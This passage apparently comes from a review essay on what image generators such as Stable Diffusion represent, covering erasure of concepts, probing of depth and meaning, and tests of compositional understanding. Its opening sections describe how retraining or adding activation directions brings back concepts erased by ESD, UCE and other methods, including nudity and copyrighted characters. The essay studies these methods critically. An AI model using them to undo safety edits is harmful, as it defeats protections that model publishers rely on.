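One way reverses the ESD procedure, training the denoiser towards the concept instead of away from it. The other is DreamBooth, a method for personalising image models, which trains on a small set of reference pictures and ties them to a rare word. A classifier gave these average results for the ten objects, in per cent:

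| Stage | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| After erasure | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| After reversed ESD training | 76.7 | 48.8 |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0 | 58.3 |

(The paper's text gives 59.03% where the table has 48.8, but the results for the ten objects average 48.8.)

Retraining took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. Liu and Zhang timed it on the cassette player, a poor choice because the classifier recognised it in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures. Some erasures were also incomplete before retraining. After UCE, the classifier still found golf balls in 68.5% of the pictures that were supposed to lack them.

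Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppress concepts without removing them. For anyone who releases a model's weights, this is right in practice, because a user can undo the edit in a few minutes. But being able to undo the edit doesn't show that the edited model still contained the concept.

DreamBooth is designed to teach a model to draw things that were not in its training data, such as one person's dog. The reference pictures show what a French horn looks like, so a model with no memory of French horns might also learn to draw one from them.

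The style results suggest that this kind of teaching took place. Erasure with ESD lowered the pictures' average CLIP similarity to descriptions of the five styles from 0.219 to 0.093, and DreamBooth then raised it to 0.666, about three times the original level. For Caravaggio, the score was 0.226 before erasure and 0.971 after retraining. Restoring a suppressed ability should bring the score back to about its original level, so a much higher score must come partly from the new training.

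Reversed ESD training, which needs no reference pictures, restored the objects to about their original level in models erased with ESD and to about two-thirds of that level in models erased with UCE. This would be good evidence of leftover knowledge if the training signal came from the edited model, because the training would then be amplifying a trace that the edit had missed. If the signal came from the original model, the edited model would just be learning to copy the original. The paper is ambiguous about which model supplied the signal. Its formula uses different symbols for the source of the signal and the edited model, but its discussion of the results refers to signals within the edited models.

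Liu and Zhang also state their criterion as a proposition: the erasure was not genuine if a small change to the weights, with a suitable prompt, lets the model draw the concept. But a small change can teach a model something new, so a model that had never learned the concept could fail this test.

How quickly an edited model relearns a concept would be more informative than the fact that it relearns it. If the edited model needed 50 training steps to draw French horns and a model trained without them needed 500, the difference would suggest that the edit had left some of the earlier learning in place. Without the second model, a rough comparison could use objects absent from the original model's training data.

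### Changing the activations

Shi and colleagues changed the edited model's activations during generation while keeping its weights, prompt and seed the same. They used six erasure methods and 13 concepts: four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 pairs of method and concept, 67 had enough usable pictures.

For cats, they wrote pairs of prompts that described the same scene, once with a cat and once with a dog, and ran the original model on both. From the denoiser's 38 blocks, they selected three whose activations responded strongly to the difference. For each block, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations and applied it to the activations of both the original and edited models. They then picked ten features that distinguished cats from dogs in the original model but much less so in the edited one.

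The average difference between the cat and dog prompts on those features, measured in the original model, gave one fixed direction for each block. The program added it to the edited model's activations at every step and every position on the grid:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

The direction stayed the same for all prompts. As a control, the researchers shuffled the same values and assigned them to randomly chosen features. They counted a pair as recovered if the share of test pictures showing the concept was at least 20 percentage points higher than with the control, and if a paired statistical test also favoured the chosen features.

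Recovery met this criterion in 40 of the 67 pairs. It succeeded in 26 of the 28 pairs involving objects or nudity and 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted material. The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, which chose the blocks by different rules, and counted a pair if either version worked. One version recovered 22 pairs and the other 37. The researchers had looked at some test results while still settling the method, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

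The control does show that the choice of direction matters, since disturbing the edited model in other ways rarely brought the concept back. In the version that recovered more pairs, the chosen features brought the concept back in 40% of test pictures on average, compared with 2% for random features and 4% for a direction made for a different concept.

### What the detectors accepted

A detector can report a concept when only part of it has returned. Shi and colleagues found pictures filled with cat fur but no cat, and box-shaped buildings where the prompt asked for a truck. In the version with more recoveries, the detector found a bicycle in every test picture for all five methods tested on bicycles. The prompts had also asked for a person, but repeated bicycle frames dominated the pictures, and the detector found a person in only 1% of them.

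Of the 40 recovered pairs, 31 also passed a check that the picture still resembled the edited model's version of the scene. Passing suggests that the scene was preserved, but is weaker evidence that the concept was recovered. All five recovered style pairs involved the painter Georges Seurat, and all passed. When the researchers tested two of them with "pointillism" as a competing label, the result changed, so the added direction may have brought back painting in dots but little else particular to Seurat.

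Shi and colleagues also had three people rate pictures from one pair, cats erased with UCE, with 20 pictures for each condition. The raters recognised a cat in 12 of the pictures made with the cat direction, 2 of those made with random features, and 18 of those from the original model. They judged that 10 of the 12 cat-direction pictures also showed the rest of the scene correctly.

### Fresh tests

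The researchers then rebuilt the experiment for cats and UCE, fixed every setting in advance, and generated pictures of new scenes. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures with the cat direction and in none of 48 with random features. This increase of 14.6 percentage points is below their 20-point criterion. In the exploratory tests, cats and UCE had reached 76%.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the exploratory tests kept only prompts and seeds with which the original model had drawn a cat. The fresh test kept all prompts and seeds, and the original model drew a cat in only 21 of 48 cases. Relative to that, the intervention recovered about a third of the cats. The effect is real but much smaller than the exploratory figures suggest.

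A second fresh test used FLUX.1-schnell, after a different erasure method had removed English springer spaniels. The detector found springers in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen direction and 8 of 48 with random features, a difference that could easily be chance. The edited model produced 6 without any intervention, and the original model produced 26.

The classifier's average confidence gives a slightly clearer result. It rose from 0.062 in the edited model to 0.107 with random features and 0.142 with the springer direction. The difference between the last two is probably not due to chance, since its uncertainty range excluded zero, but more than half of the total rise came from disturbing the network at random.

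### A direction that draws cats by itself

Shi and colleagues warn that both the autoencoder and the direction carry information about the concept from the original model. They tested an earlier version of the cat direction on an ESD-x model with prompts for dogs. The detector found cats in 2 of 40 pictures without the intervention and in 29 of 40 with it, while the number of pictures with a recognisable dog fell from 32 to 20. With random features instead of the cat direction, 3 pictures had cats and 35 had dogs.

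The direction can put cats into pictures whose prompts don't mention them, so when it produces a cat from the prompt "a cat on a sofa", the word "cat" may be contributing very little. The researchers list several explanations that remain possible. The edit may have weakened the cat signal without removing it, the intervention may bypass the edited part of the network, or the model may build a cat out of the information the direction supplies.

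The second explanation fits most of the methods well. Five of the six, including UCE and ESD-x, changed only the cross-attention weights, leaving the rest identical to the original. If the original model's other layers could turn a certain pattern of activations into an image of a cat, the same layers in the edited model should be able to do much the same. In that case, the experiment confirms that the edit was local, which the researchers already knew from comparing the weights.

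ESD-u is more interesting because it changed the other layers and left cross-attention unchanged. Recovery met the criterion in 5 of its 13 pairs, compared with 35 of 54 for the other methods. Recovery failed for cats and fire hydrants but worked for bicycles and trucks. This would be expected if ESD-u damaged some of what the model uses to draw certain objects, though 13 pairs are too few to be confident.

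A direction taken from the edited model's own activations would bring in less outside information. Researchers could add noise to photographs of cats and dogs, run the edited model on them with an empty prompt, and subtract its activations for dogs from those for cats. If adding that difference during generation produced cats, the edited model must still have distinguished cats from dogs in a form that its later layers could use.

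Failed recoveries are no easier to interpret. The chosen features never brought back Monet's style after any of the erasure methods. But when Shi and colleagues instead used the average difference across all the activations in a block, the detector found Monet's style in 88% of the test pictures for ESD-u. These pictures had his brushwork but not his composition. The detector had found the style in only 47% of the original model's pictures from the same prompts and seeds, so the average difference was probably adding the style itself, regardless of what the edited model had retained about Monet.

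## Evidence from inside the network: depth, word meaning and visual associations

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on flat pictures with no information about distance, but a weighted sum of its activations can roughly recover how far away each part of a scene is, and changing those activations moves the objects. Other properties are easier to find elsewhere in the system. Human ratings of how dangerous a bear is, for example, are easier to predict from the text encoder than from the denoiser. Researchers therefore have to specify which network their evidence comes from. In two well-known studies of "concepts", it doesn't come from the denoiser.

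### Reading depth from the activations

To test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the geometry of a scene, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 steps. Generated scenes have no true distances to measure, so other networks supplied the labels. MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel, and TRACER outlined the main object. The researchers discarded explicit, distorted and flat pictures, and those in which TRACER found no object. They trained their probes on 246 of the remaining 617 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

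The depth probe applies the same weights w at every position on the grid:

predicted depth at a position = w · activation at that position

In the layer that gave the best result, w has 1,280 numbers and the grid is 16 by 16, so the program enlarges the predicted map to the size of the picture. A similar probe decides whether each position belongs to the main object or the background. The researchers trained separate probes for every step and for each of the denoiser's 16 self-attention layers, in which positions on the grid exchange information. They also ran the probes on the image autoencoder and on an untrained denoiser:

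| Source of the activations | Step | Overlap with the main object | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The overlap is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. The depth error has no physical unit and is useful only for comparison.

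The untrained denoiser's poor scores show that the probes did not succeed just because they had many weights to fit. The autoencoder's scores show that even the finished picture, when compressed, does not contain depth in a simple form. But some of the success could come from typical layouts, since the bottom of a photograph is usually near and the top far away. A useful extra baseline would be to predict the average depth map of the training pictures every time. Because the depth labels come from MiDaS, the probe predicts what MiDaS would estimate from the finished picture, including any mistakes.

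The probe could outline the main object by the second step and showed the layout of a hotel room by the fifth, after which accuracy hardly improved. MiDaS could not estimate the room's depth from the unfinished pictures until step 11. This comparison may exaggerate the denoiser's lead, because MiDaS was not built for pictures full of noise. It would be fairer to run MiDaS on the clean picture that the denoiser predicts at each step. Still, the early timing agrees with the findings of Tinaz and colleagues, who could partly read the layout in the first of 50 steps.

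### Moving an object by changing the activations

To test whether the denoiser uses the depth information, Chen and colleagues kept the prompt, seed and weights the same and changed only the activations. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the activations until the probe, whose weights stayed fixed, predicted the shifted outline. They then let the denoiser continue. They did this in the first five steps, with five different shifts for each test picture.

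In the finished pictures, the main object's median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69. Without the intervention it would have been 0.46, because the shifted outline still partly covers a large object's original position. For example, a square 326 pixels wide overlaps with its original position by 0.46 after moving 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically. An overlap of 0.69 could mean that the square moved about half that distance, or that it moved the full distance and changed shape.

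The depth intervention worked the same way but changed all the self-attention layers in the first three steps. The median error between the intended depth map and the one MiDaS estimated from the new picture was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture.

The intervention is much stronger evidence than the probe alone. With a linear depth probe, the gradient at each position is a multiple of the same vector w, so it can only push towards "nearer" or "farther". The researchers' optimiser rescales each number separately, so the changes do not follow w exactly. The intervention therefore supplies a layout but very little information about what to draw there. If a motorbike appears in the new position, its wheels and paintwork must come from the prompt and the rest of the network.

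Alternatively, any strong disturbance in part of the grid may attract the main object. Researchers could test this by adding a random vector of the same size at the same positions. If the object moved there just as often, the effect would not depend on the direction the probe found.

In a few further examples, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth map to another part of the scene and gradually increased its depth. A second object appeared there and looked farther away as the depth increased. In one example it also became smaller, but this is weak evidence that the model applied perspective, because the researchers had already shrunk the object in the depth map. The results support a representation of relative distance, but not a full three-dimensional model of the scene, because a depth map covers only the surfaces visible from one viewpoint.

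### Depth and viewpoint in later models

*A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's features also carry information about shadows, the orientation of surfaces and which object supports another, with weaker results for material and for whether one object hides another. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), probes on the video generator WAN2.1-14B had a depth error of 0.323, compared with 0.534 for DINOv2, a vision network trained on still images without labels. The gap remained with smaller probes.

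The most careful recent test concerns camera direction. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere whose centres stayed on the same two pixels as the camera moved around them, so probes could use only cues such as perspective, shading and shadows. Ding tested eight models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer.

For camera paths like those used in training, a small network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did about as well as the probes. At camera positions outside that range, its average error rose to 63 degrees, while the PixArt-α probe's was 6.5 and the Stable Diffusion 3 probe's was 22. The models' activations must therefore encode direction in a form that generalises better than those measurements. For scanned household objects, however, the probes on both diffusion transformers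 had errors above 90 degrees outside the training range, no better than guessing.

Ding then removed the two directions that best tracked the camera from PixArt-α's activations at the seventh block of the denoiser. This raised the error of a probe on the next block from 7 to 37 degrees. Removing six other directions, which accounted for at least as much variation, raised the error to only 9 degrees, although it disturbed the denoiser's noise prediction almost four times as much. So later blocks get much of their information about the camera from those two directions.

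But when Ding set these directions to a new camera angle throughout generation, the view turned by at most 7 degrees, rather than the requested 90 or 180. The spheres' material and the shadows changed instead. According to Ding, the viewpoint depends on evidence spread across the floor and background, which the edit at the spheres did not reach. Changing the whole picture's activations, as Chen and colleagues did for depth, might work better. The test covered only eight pictures, but it shows that a network can pass readable information from layer to layer without that information controlling the scene in the expected way.

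In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) tested depth by having an image generator draw it. They trained Google's Nano Banana Pro further on vision tasks, including producing pictures whose colours encode distance in metres. On four collections of photographs, its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for an average of 92.9% of pixels, compared with 91.8% for the specialist model Depth Anything 3. The researchers conclude that the generator already had the necessary representations. This is plausible because the extra training was light and included no real depth measurements, but it did include simulated ones. Giving the same training to a network that had never generated pictures would show how much of this ability came from the original model.

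Without such training, results vary widely. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) found that Seedream-5.0 and FLUX.2-dev did badly or failed when asked for depth maps. Qwen-Edit did well, but its training had included depth estimation. The failures don't show that FLUX.2-dev lacks depth information, because a model may use depth to arrange a street scene without being able to draw a depth map on request.

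### Which component holds a meaning

Depth varies from one seed to the next, even with the same prompt. The text encoder produces the same vectors for "a car in the street" whether the car ends up near or far away. It therefore can't be the source of a particular picture's depth map, though it might supply the kind of general knowledge that people have about cars.

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, used a collection of human ratings of 1,000 nouns. People had rated each noun from 1 to 5 on 229 questions, such as "is it dangerous?" and "does it have corners?". The researchers gave Stable Diffusion each noun as a one-word prompt with 50 seeds. They then trained linear probes to predict the ratings from each layer of the CLIP text encoder and, at every denoising step, from the denoiser's output and its bottleneck,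 where the U-Net's grid is smallest. They tested the probes on nouns left out of the training.

The prediction error was lowest at the last layer of CLIP, higher at the bottleneck and higher still at the output. Even so, 99.74% of the probes on the final compressed picture did better than chance. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP provides the human-like meaning and that the diffusion process acts as a "visual decoder".

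Their design could not have found additional information about the ratings in the denoiser, because a noun's ratings are the same for every picture and the denoiser receives the noun only through CLIP. The components can differ only in how easily a probe can extract the ratings. The denoiser could have made them easier to extract, for example by using what it had learned about how bears look, but it did not at the two places tested.

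But that comparison favours CLIP. A noun has one set of text vectors but 50 different pictures, in which the bear may be large or small, on the left or on the right. A single weighted sum of the whole output does not easily capture an object whose position changes from picture to picture. The bottleneck may also have been the wrong place to look. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) found that the layers of Stable Diffusion's denoiser that best matched human judgments were in the part of the U-Net that enlarges the grid again.

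Linhardt and colleagues used photographs instead of prompts. People had picked the odd one out from sets of three, and the researchers checked whether the denoiser's activations identified the same one. Without text, the best layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 matched people's choices 45% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with each other, the maximum is about 67%. So the denoiser has some human-like structure of its own, though less than networks trained to match images with text. Heavy noise reduced the match with people's choices, but adding the object's name restored most of what was lost.

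Braunstein and colleagues also compared which attributes go together in human ratings with which have similar probe weights. The two agreed for 64.8% of pairs in CLIP, 70.9% at the bottleneck and 75.8% at the output. This order is the reverse of the order by prediction error, which also complicates their conclusion. They treat CLIP's separation of attributes that people associate as an advantage, but it makes CLIP less like people. The probes in the three places used very different numbers of inputs, so neither ranking is strong evidence.

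The results still matter for claims that "the diffusion model" has learned a meaning. Stable Diffusion as a whole may encode that bears are dangerous even if training the denoiser contributed nothing to that information. To test what the denoiser can learn on its own, researchers could replace each noun's text vectors with random ones and train a new denoiser on the same pictures, as Wang and colleagues did for spatial relations. If probes could then predict the ratings of nouns they had not been trained on, the denoiser must have learned how the nouns relate from the pictures alone.

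### Tracing the prompt through the system

Interventions can also help to locate a concept. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, researchers run a model with a corrupted prompt and restore selected activations from a normal run. If the requested object or style returns, the restored activations carry what was missing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used this method and found that many parts of Stable Diffusion's U-Net contributed, with different attributes depending on different parts. In the text encoder, the missing content returned only when researchers restored the first self-attention layer's activations at the last token of the prompt's subject.

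This supports a role for both networks, but it doesn't mean that the text encoder stores everything about an object in one layer, because restoring an early activation also repairs the layers that depend on it. The result also doesn't hold for all models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found no such single place in the text encoders of SDXL, which uses two versions of CLIP, or DeepFloyd, which uses T5.

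In Qwen-Image, the prompt's meaning reaches the picture less directly. The vision-language encoder takes input in a chat format, so the software adds fixed formatting tokens after the user's prompt. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors for these tokens with an average over 100 prompts. The pictures mostly kept the same object, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, so the encoder's output for the formatting tokens contained little information about the prompt.

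According to the paper's interventions, the image positions take in the prompt's meaning in the denoiser's first block, and the same formatting tokens pick up the object's identity from the image in the second. Later blocks rely mainly on these tokens to maintain that identity. For the prompt "An apple", 23% of the image positions' attention went to the five formatting tokens and only 2% to the prompt's two tokens.

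The encoder is still the source of the word's meaning, but the denoiser keeps its own representation of it in a different place. The question of which component "holds" the apple therefore has no single answer. One component may supply the concept, another may maintain it during generation, and the concept may be easiest to read with a probe in a third place.

### Conceptor and the peppers that resemble fingers

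Chefer and colleagues developed a method called Conceptor, which describes a concept as a weighted mixture of words. It starts with 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion has generated for a prompt such as "sweet peppers". A small network assigns a weight α to each of about 50,000 tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary, and the program adds up their vectors:

mixture = α_1 · word_1 + α_2 · word_2 + …

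The program adds noise to the pictures and has the denoiser predict that noise, given the mixture in place of the concept's name. It then adjusts the small network to reduce the prediction error, plus a penalty that favours mixtures dominated by a few words. At the end, it keeps the 50 words with the largest weights.

To explain a single picture, the method removes one word at a time and generates the picture again from the same seed. If the new picture is nearly identical according to CLIP, it leaves the word out. For one picture of sweet peppers, the remaining words included "fingers", which contributed the shape. A snake depended on "gecko" and "twisted", and a camel got its texture and colour from "cashmere". In a picture of a crane (the machine), reducing the weight of "stork" changed the machine's structure, which suggests that both meanings of "crane" had affected the picture.

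These mixtures reproduce the original pictures well. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of pictures, where lower is better, they scored 9.8 over 188 concepts. The best alternative scored 18.2, and two sets of Stable Diffusion's own pictures from the same prompts scored 7.1 when compared with each other.

But the method doesn't examine the denoiser's activations during the original run. It uses the model's weights to find a substitute prompt, and the evidence that a word matters comes from the pictures. Removing "fingers" from the mixture shows how the model responds to that mixture, but not that the ordinary prompt "sweet peppers" activates anything related to fingers. Many other mixtures might produce similar pictures, because the vocabulary has far more words than each word vector has numbers.

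The mixtures are fairly stable. Across three sets of training pictures and starting points, 72% to 80% of the top ten words stayed the same. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the words, but all three runs used the same procedure, which could favour the same words each time. In a user study, participants preferred Conceptor's words to two alternatives in 70% of answers, but they judged how well the words described the pictures, not whether the model had used them.

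Chefer and colleagues also found that a word can have a different effect in a mixture than on its own. By itself, "link" produces the video-game character Link, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides. "Fingers" might similarly contribute only a long, rounded shape. Researchers could test this by training a sparse autoencoder on the denoiser and finding features that are active when it generates fingers. The association would be inside the denoiser if those features were also active for the ordinary prompt "sweet peppers", and if suppressing them changed the peppers' shape more than suppressing unrelated features did.

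### Blindspots seen through another network

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder without looking inside the generator. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) defines a blindspot as a concept that appears much less or much more in generated pictures than in real ones. The researchers took 10,000 captioned real pictures and generated new ones from the same captions with each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then ran all the pictures through DINOv2 and used a sparse autoencoder to express its activations in terms of 32,000 features.

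For each feature, they compared the average activation on generated and real pictures:

δ = 1 / (1 + e^−(average on generated pictures − average on real pictures))

A δ of 0.5 means no difference. A concept counted as suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to differences of about −2.2 and +2.2 in average activation, so a δ of 0.1 doesn't mean that the concept appears a tenth as often. The score also depends on both how many pictures contain the concept and how strongly DINOv2 responds to it.

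The models suppressed bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated palm trees and wood backgrounds. Some problems affected only one model. For instance, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew. The two Stable Diffusion models' scores correlated at 0.82, but Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. The differences therefore depend partly on the model and can't all come from DINOv2 or the captions.

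The study treats each generator as "a black box", so its findings are about output, even though the features come from inside a network. They don't show that Stable Diffusion lacks a representation of bird feeders. A caption might not mention the feeder in the real picture, giving the generator no reason to draw one. Or the generator might draw feeders that people recognise but that DINOv2 responds to less strongly. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method will miss concepts that DINOv2 or the sparse autoencoder represents poorly.

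They also found larger differences for concepts that were rare in the real pictures. Generators may well learn rare concepts less reliably, but averages based on few examples also vary more by chance. Comparing two halves of the real pictures would show how much difference to expect from chance alone.

To follow up on the bird feeders, researchers could prompt each model for "a bird feeder" with many seeds and have people check the images. If the feeders were still missing, probes could test whether the denoiser distinguishes real photographs of feeders from similar scenes without them. A model might fail to draw a feeder because its text encoder represents the phrase poorly, because its denoiser has not learned the object, or because the denoiser has learned the object but doesn't link it to the phrase. DINOv2's activations can't show which of these is the cause.

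## Whether images can justify claims about understanding

In a 2022 test of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, people accepted only about 22% of its pictures as matches for prompts such as "a box on a knife". The researchers concluded that image generators did not yet grasp even basic relations. When another group later ran nearly the same prompts on DALL-E 3, people accepted more than 80% of the pictures for "on", "in" and "near". These results alone don't justify concluding that DALL-E 2 lacked understanding or that DALL-E 3 had some. Either conclusion also depends on what pictures can reveal about a system and what "understanding" means.

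### What a set of pictures can establish

Changing one word of a prompt while keeping the seed and settings fixed is a causal experiment on the whole system, because any difference in the picture must come from that word. Over many seeds, such experiments can also rule out explanations of how the system works, even if its weights are secret. Suppose a system draws the tiger as the chaser in 90 of 100 pictures for "a tiger chasing a rabbit" and in 40 of 100 for "a rabbit chasing a tiger". A system that ignored word order would draw the tiger as the chaser about equally often for both prompts. This system must therefore use word order somewhere, although many of its pictures for the second prompt are wrong.

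Success on a wide range of prompts rules out another explanation, that the system only looks up stored pictures. With 100 adjectives, 1,000 nouns and 20 relations, there are (100 × 1,000)² × 20, or 200 billion, possible prompts like "a red box on a blue cup". The 860 million weights of Stable Diffusion's denoiser, at 16 bits each, hold about 14 billion bits, less than a tenth of a bit per prompt. If a model did well on a random sample of these prompts, it couldn't be using a table of finished pictures. It might still combine stored fragments by crude rules, and the argument only covers the range of prompts on which someone has measured success.

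Some philosophers think that understanding is just having the right abilities. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), quotes Michael Dummett's view that a robot that behaved in all the essential ways like a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as a person to know what the language means, however different its mechanism. If that is right, a broad enough record of success is what we mean by understanding, not evidence of some further hidden state, and the remaining dispute is about which abilities count. These presumably include drawing what a sentence describes, but also answering questions about the scene and predicting what would happen next.

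### Arguing from failures

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that drawing well is a poor sign of understanding, by which he means knowledge that a system can reason with and act on. His *Form, function, and the giant gulf* separates three questions: whether text-to-image systems make good pictures, whether the pictures match the text, and whether the systems understand the world the pictures depict.

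Images of impossible scenes are a poor test of understanding because nobody can say what the correct image would look like. Marcus therefore asked for images that could be clearly judged right or wrong, such as a bicycle with labels on the parts that roll on the ground, or a person with "the parts that hold things" in purple. Stable Diffusion mostly failed. Marcus found one marginal success in nine further tries at the purple hands.

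But Stable Diffusion also had trouble with "a white bicycle with green wheels", which names the part. It may therefore have failed on the function prompts because it struggles to put a colour on the right part. A better test would first find parts that the model can colour when the prompt names them. If it could draw orange pedals but not "the parts that you push with your feet" in orange, then either the model would lack the link between pedals and their function, or its text encoder would be unable to express that link.

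Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested DALL-E 2 more systematically in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They chose eight physical relations, such as "in" and "under", and seven that involve an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". They wrote five prompts for each relation using pairs from a list of 12 objects and agents, and kept the first 18 pictures for each prompt, 1,350 in all. Then 169 people selected the pictures that matched the prompt. Average agreement was 28.4% for the relations with agents and 16.9% for the physical ones.

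Conwell and Ullman also used DALL-E 2's failures to reinterpret its successes. On average, people accepted 87% of its pictures of "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% of those of "a monkey touching an iguana". It could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. They argue that the choice of objects would matter less if the model had learned a general rule for "touching" or "in". The successes more likely reflect training pictures in which children touch bowls and spoons stand in cups.

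This is a better argument than a count of failures, though the comparisons are imperfect. People judged only whether the whole picture matched the prompt, so a picture without an iguana counted as a failure of "touching". The spoon example changes the relation as well as the order of the objects. The prompt "a child and a bowl" would have been a useful control. If the child touched the bowl just as often in those pictures, the word "touching" would have contributed nothing to the 87%.

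Informal tests have similar problems. The linguist Hadas Kotek (2023) gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL sentences from introductory linguistics courses. "Red apples and oranges" and "red oranges and apples" produced indistinguishable pictures, and "the old man the boats", in which "man" is a verb, produced an old man and some boats. Kotek concluded that the models did no real parsing. The fruit example is fair evidence that the models have trouble with word order, but the boat sentence is a harsh test because it also misleads human readers at first. Kotek showed only the first one or two pictures for each prompt, too few to detect a weak effect of word order.

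### How later systems do on such tests

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts on DALL-E 3, after rewording 25 of them to satisfy its content rules. People accepted more of its pictures than DALL-E 2's for every relation tested. The gains were largest for relations like "on", "in" and "near", where agreement for DALL-E 2 had been below 40%.

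They then swapped the roles, so that a rabbit chased a tiger. Agreement fell sharply for "on", "in" and "chasing", but hardly at all for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't change the meaning. Agreement was also low for most prompts that combined two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

Fu and colleagues attribute the drop for swapped roles to the rarity of such scenes in the training data. To test this, they used a language model to estimate how likely each prompt was as a sentence, and found a rank correlation of 0.09 between these estimates and people's acceptance of the pictures. The correlation is statistically detectable but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. Either rarity matters much less than they suggest, or the probability of a sentence is a poor measure of how often such scenes appeared in DALL-E 3's training data.

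Newer systems still fail often on harder tests. In *Everything in Its Place* (2026), a spatial benchmark of 23 models, Google's Nano Banana scored 61.7 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 60.5. Nano Banana's results on the ten parts of the benchmark ranged from 31.8 to 82.2. In *RS-Gen* (2026), a comparison on tasks about time, cause, space and logic put the accuracy of GPT-Image-2 at 49.4% and of Nano Banana Pro at 48.3%, while both scored above 94 for visual plausibility. A convincing picture is therefore weak evidence that the system has solved the task. (These are not the newest products either. *GenOlympiad* (2026) already cites GPT-Image-2.5.)

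None of the open models that Elfatairy and colleagues tested got more than 8.4% of pictures right at the highest complexity, four statements per prompt. The survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) reports that, in general, models often get the kinds of objects and their colours right, but relations such as "on" are notably harder.

Some recorded failures, however, are scoring errors. GenEval, an older benchmark of objects, colours and positions, scores pictures with an automatic detector. *EPIC* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its own system's pictures that the detector had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, so people should check a sample. Even so, most of the 227 pictures probably don't show that the system lacks an ability.

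### Failing a test and lacking the ability

Even a real failure may be weak evidence of what a system has learned. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction that psychologists use for infants and animals. Competence is what a creature or system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They seem to know about gravity but lack the motor control to show it.

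Firestone recommends removing such obstacles before concluding that a machine lacks an ability. One way is to test people under the same limits as the machine. Image classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". When researchers made people choose from such labels too, people's choices agreed with the machine's more often than expected by chance.

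Image generators face obstacles of their own, including the text encoder, the guidance strength and the wording of the prompt. As the small blue circles showed, a network may be able to draw a combination before ordinary prompts produce it. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) gives a larger example. Asked for a pigeon with packages tied to its back, Stable Diffusion 3 drew both but left the packages detached. When guided with intermediate representations of the text, it drew the packages tied on. Its failure without that guidance therefore didn't mean that it couldn't draw the arrangement.

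The distinction could be used to excuse every failure, so there must also be a way to show that a system lacks an ability. In an example Firestone gives, nine image-recognition networks could learn to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks had the same two possible answers as people, and blurred vision couldn't explain why people did better. Firestone considers it reasonable to infer a real difference in ability once such obstacles are ruled out, and this inference doesn't require looking inside the networks.

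Comparisons with people can also be unfair to machines. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias it calls "anthropofabulation", in which critics score machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Marcus's essay doesn't include any drawings that people made from the same bicycle prompts. People would surely know what pedals are for, but they might draw them in odd places, and a judge who saw only the sketches could underestimate their understanding.

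### The same behaviour from a different process

Firestone's distinction is mostly a reason not to read too much into failures. Block, whose argument concerns success, defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

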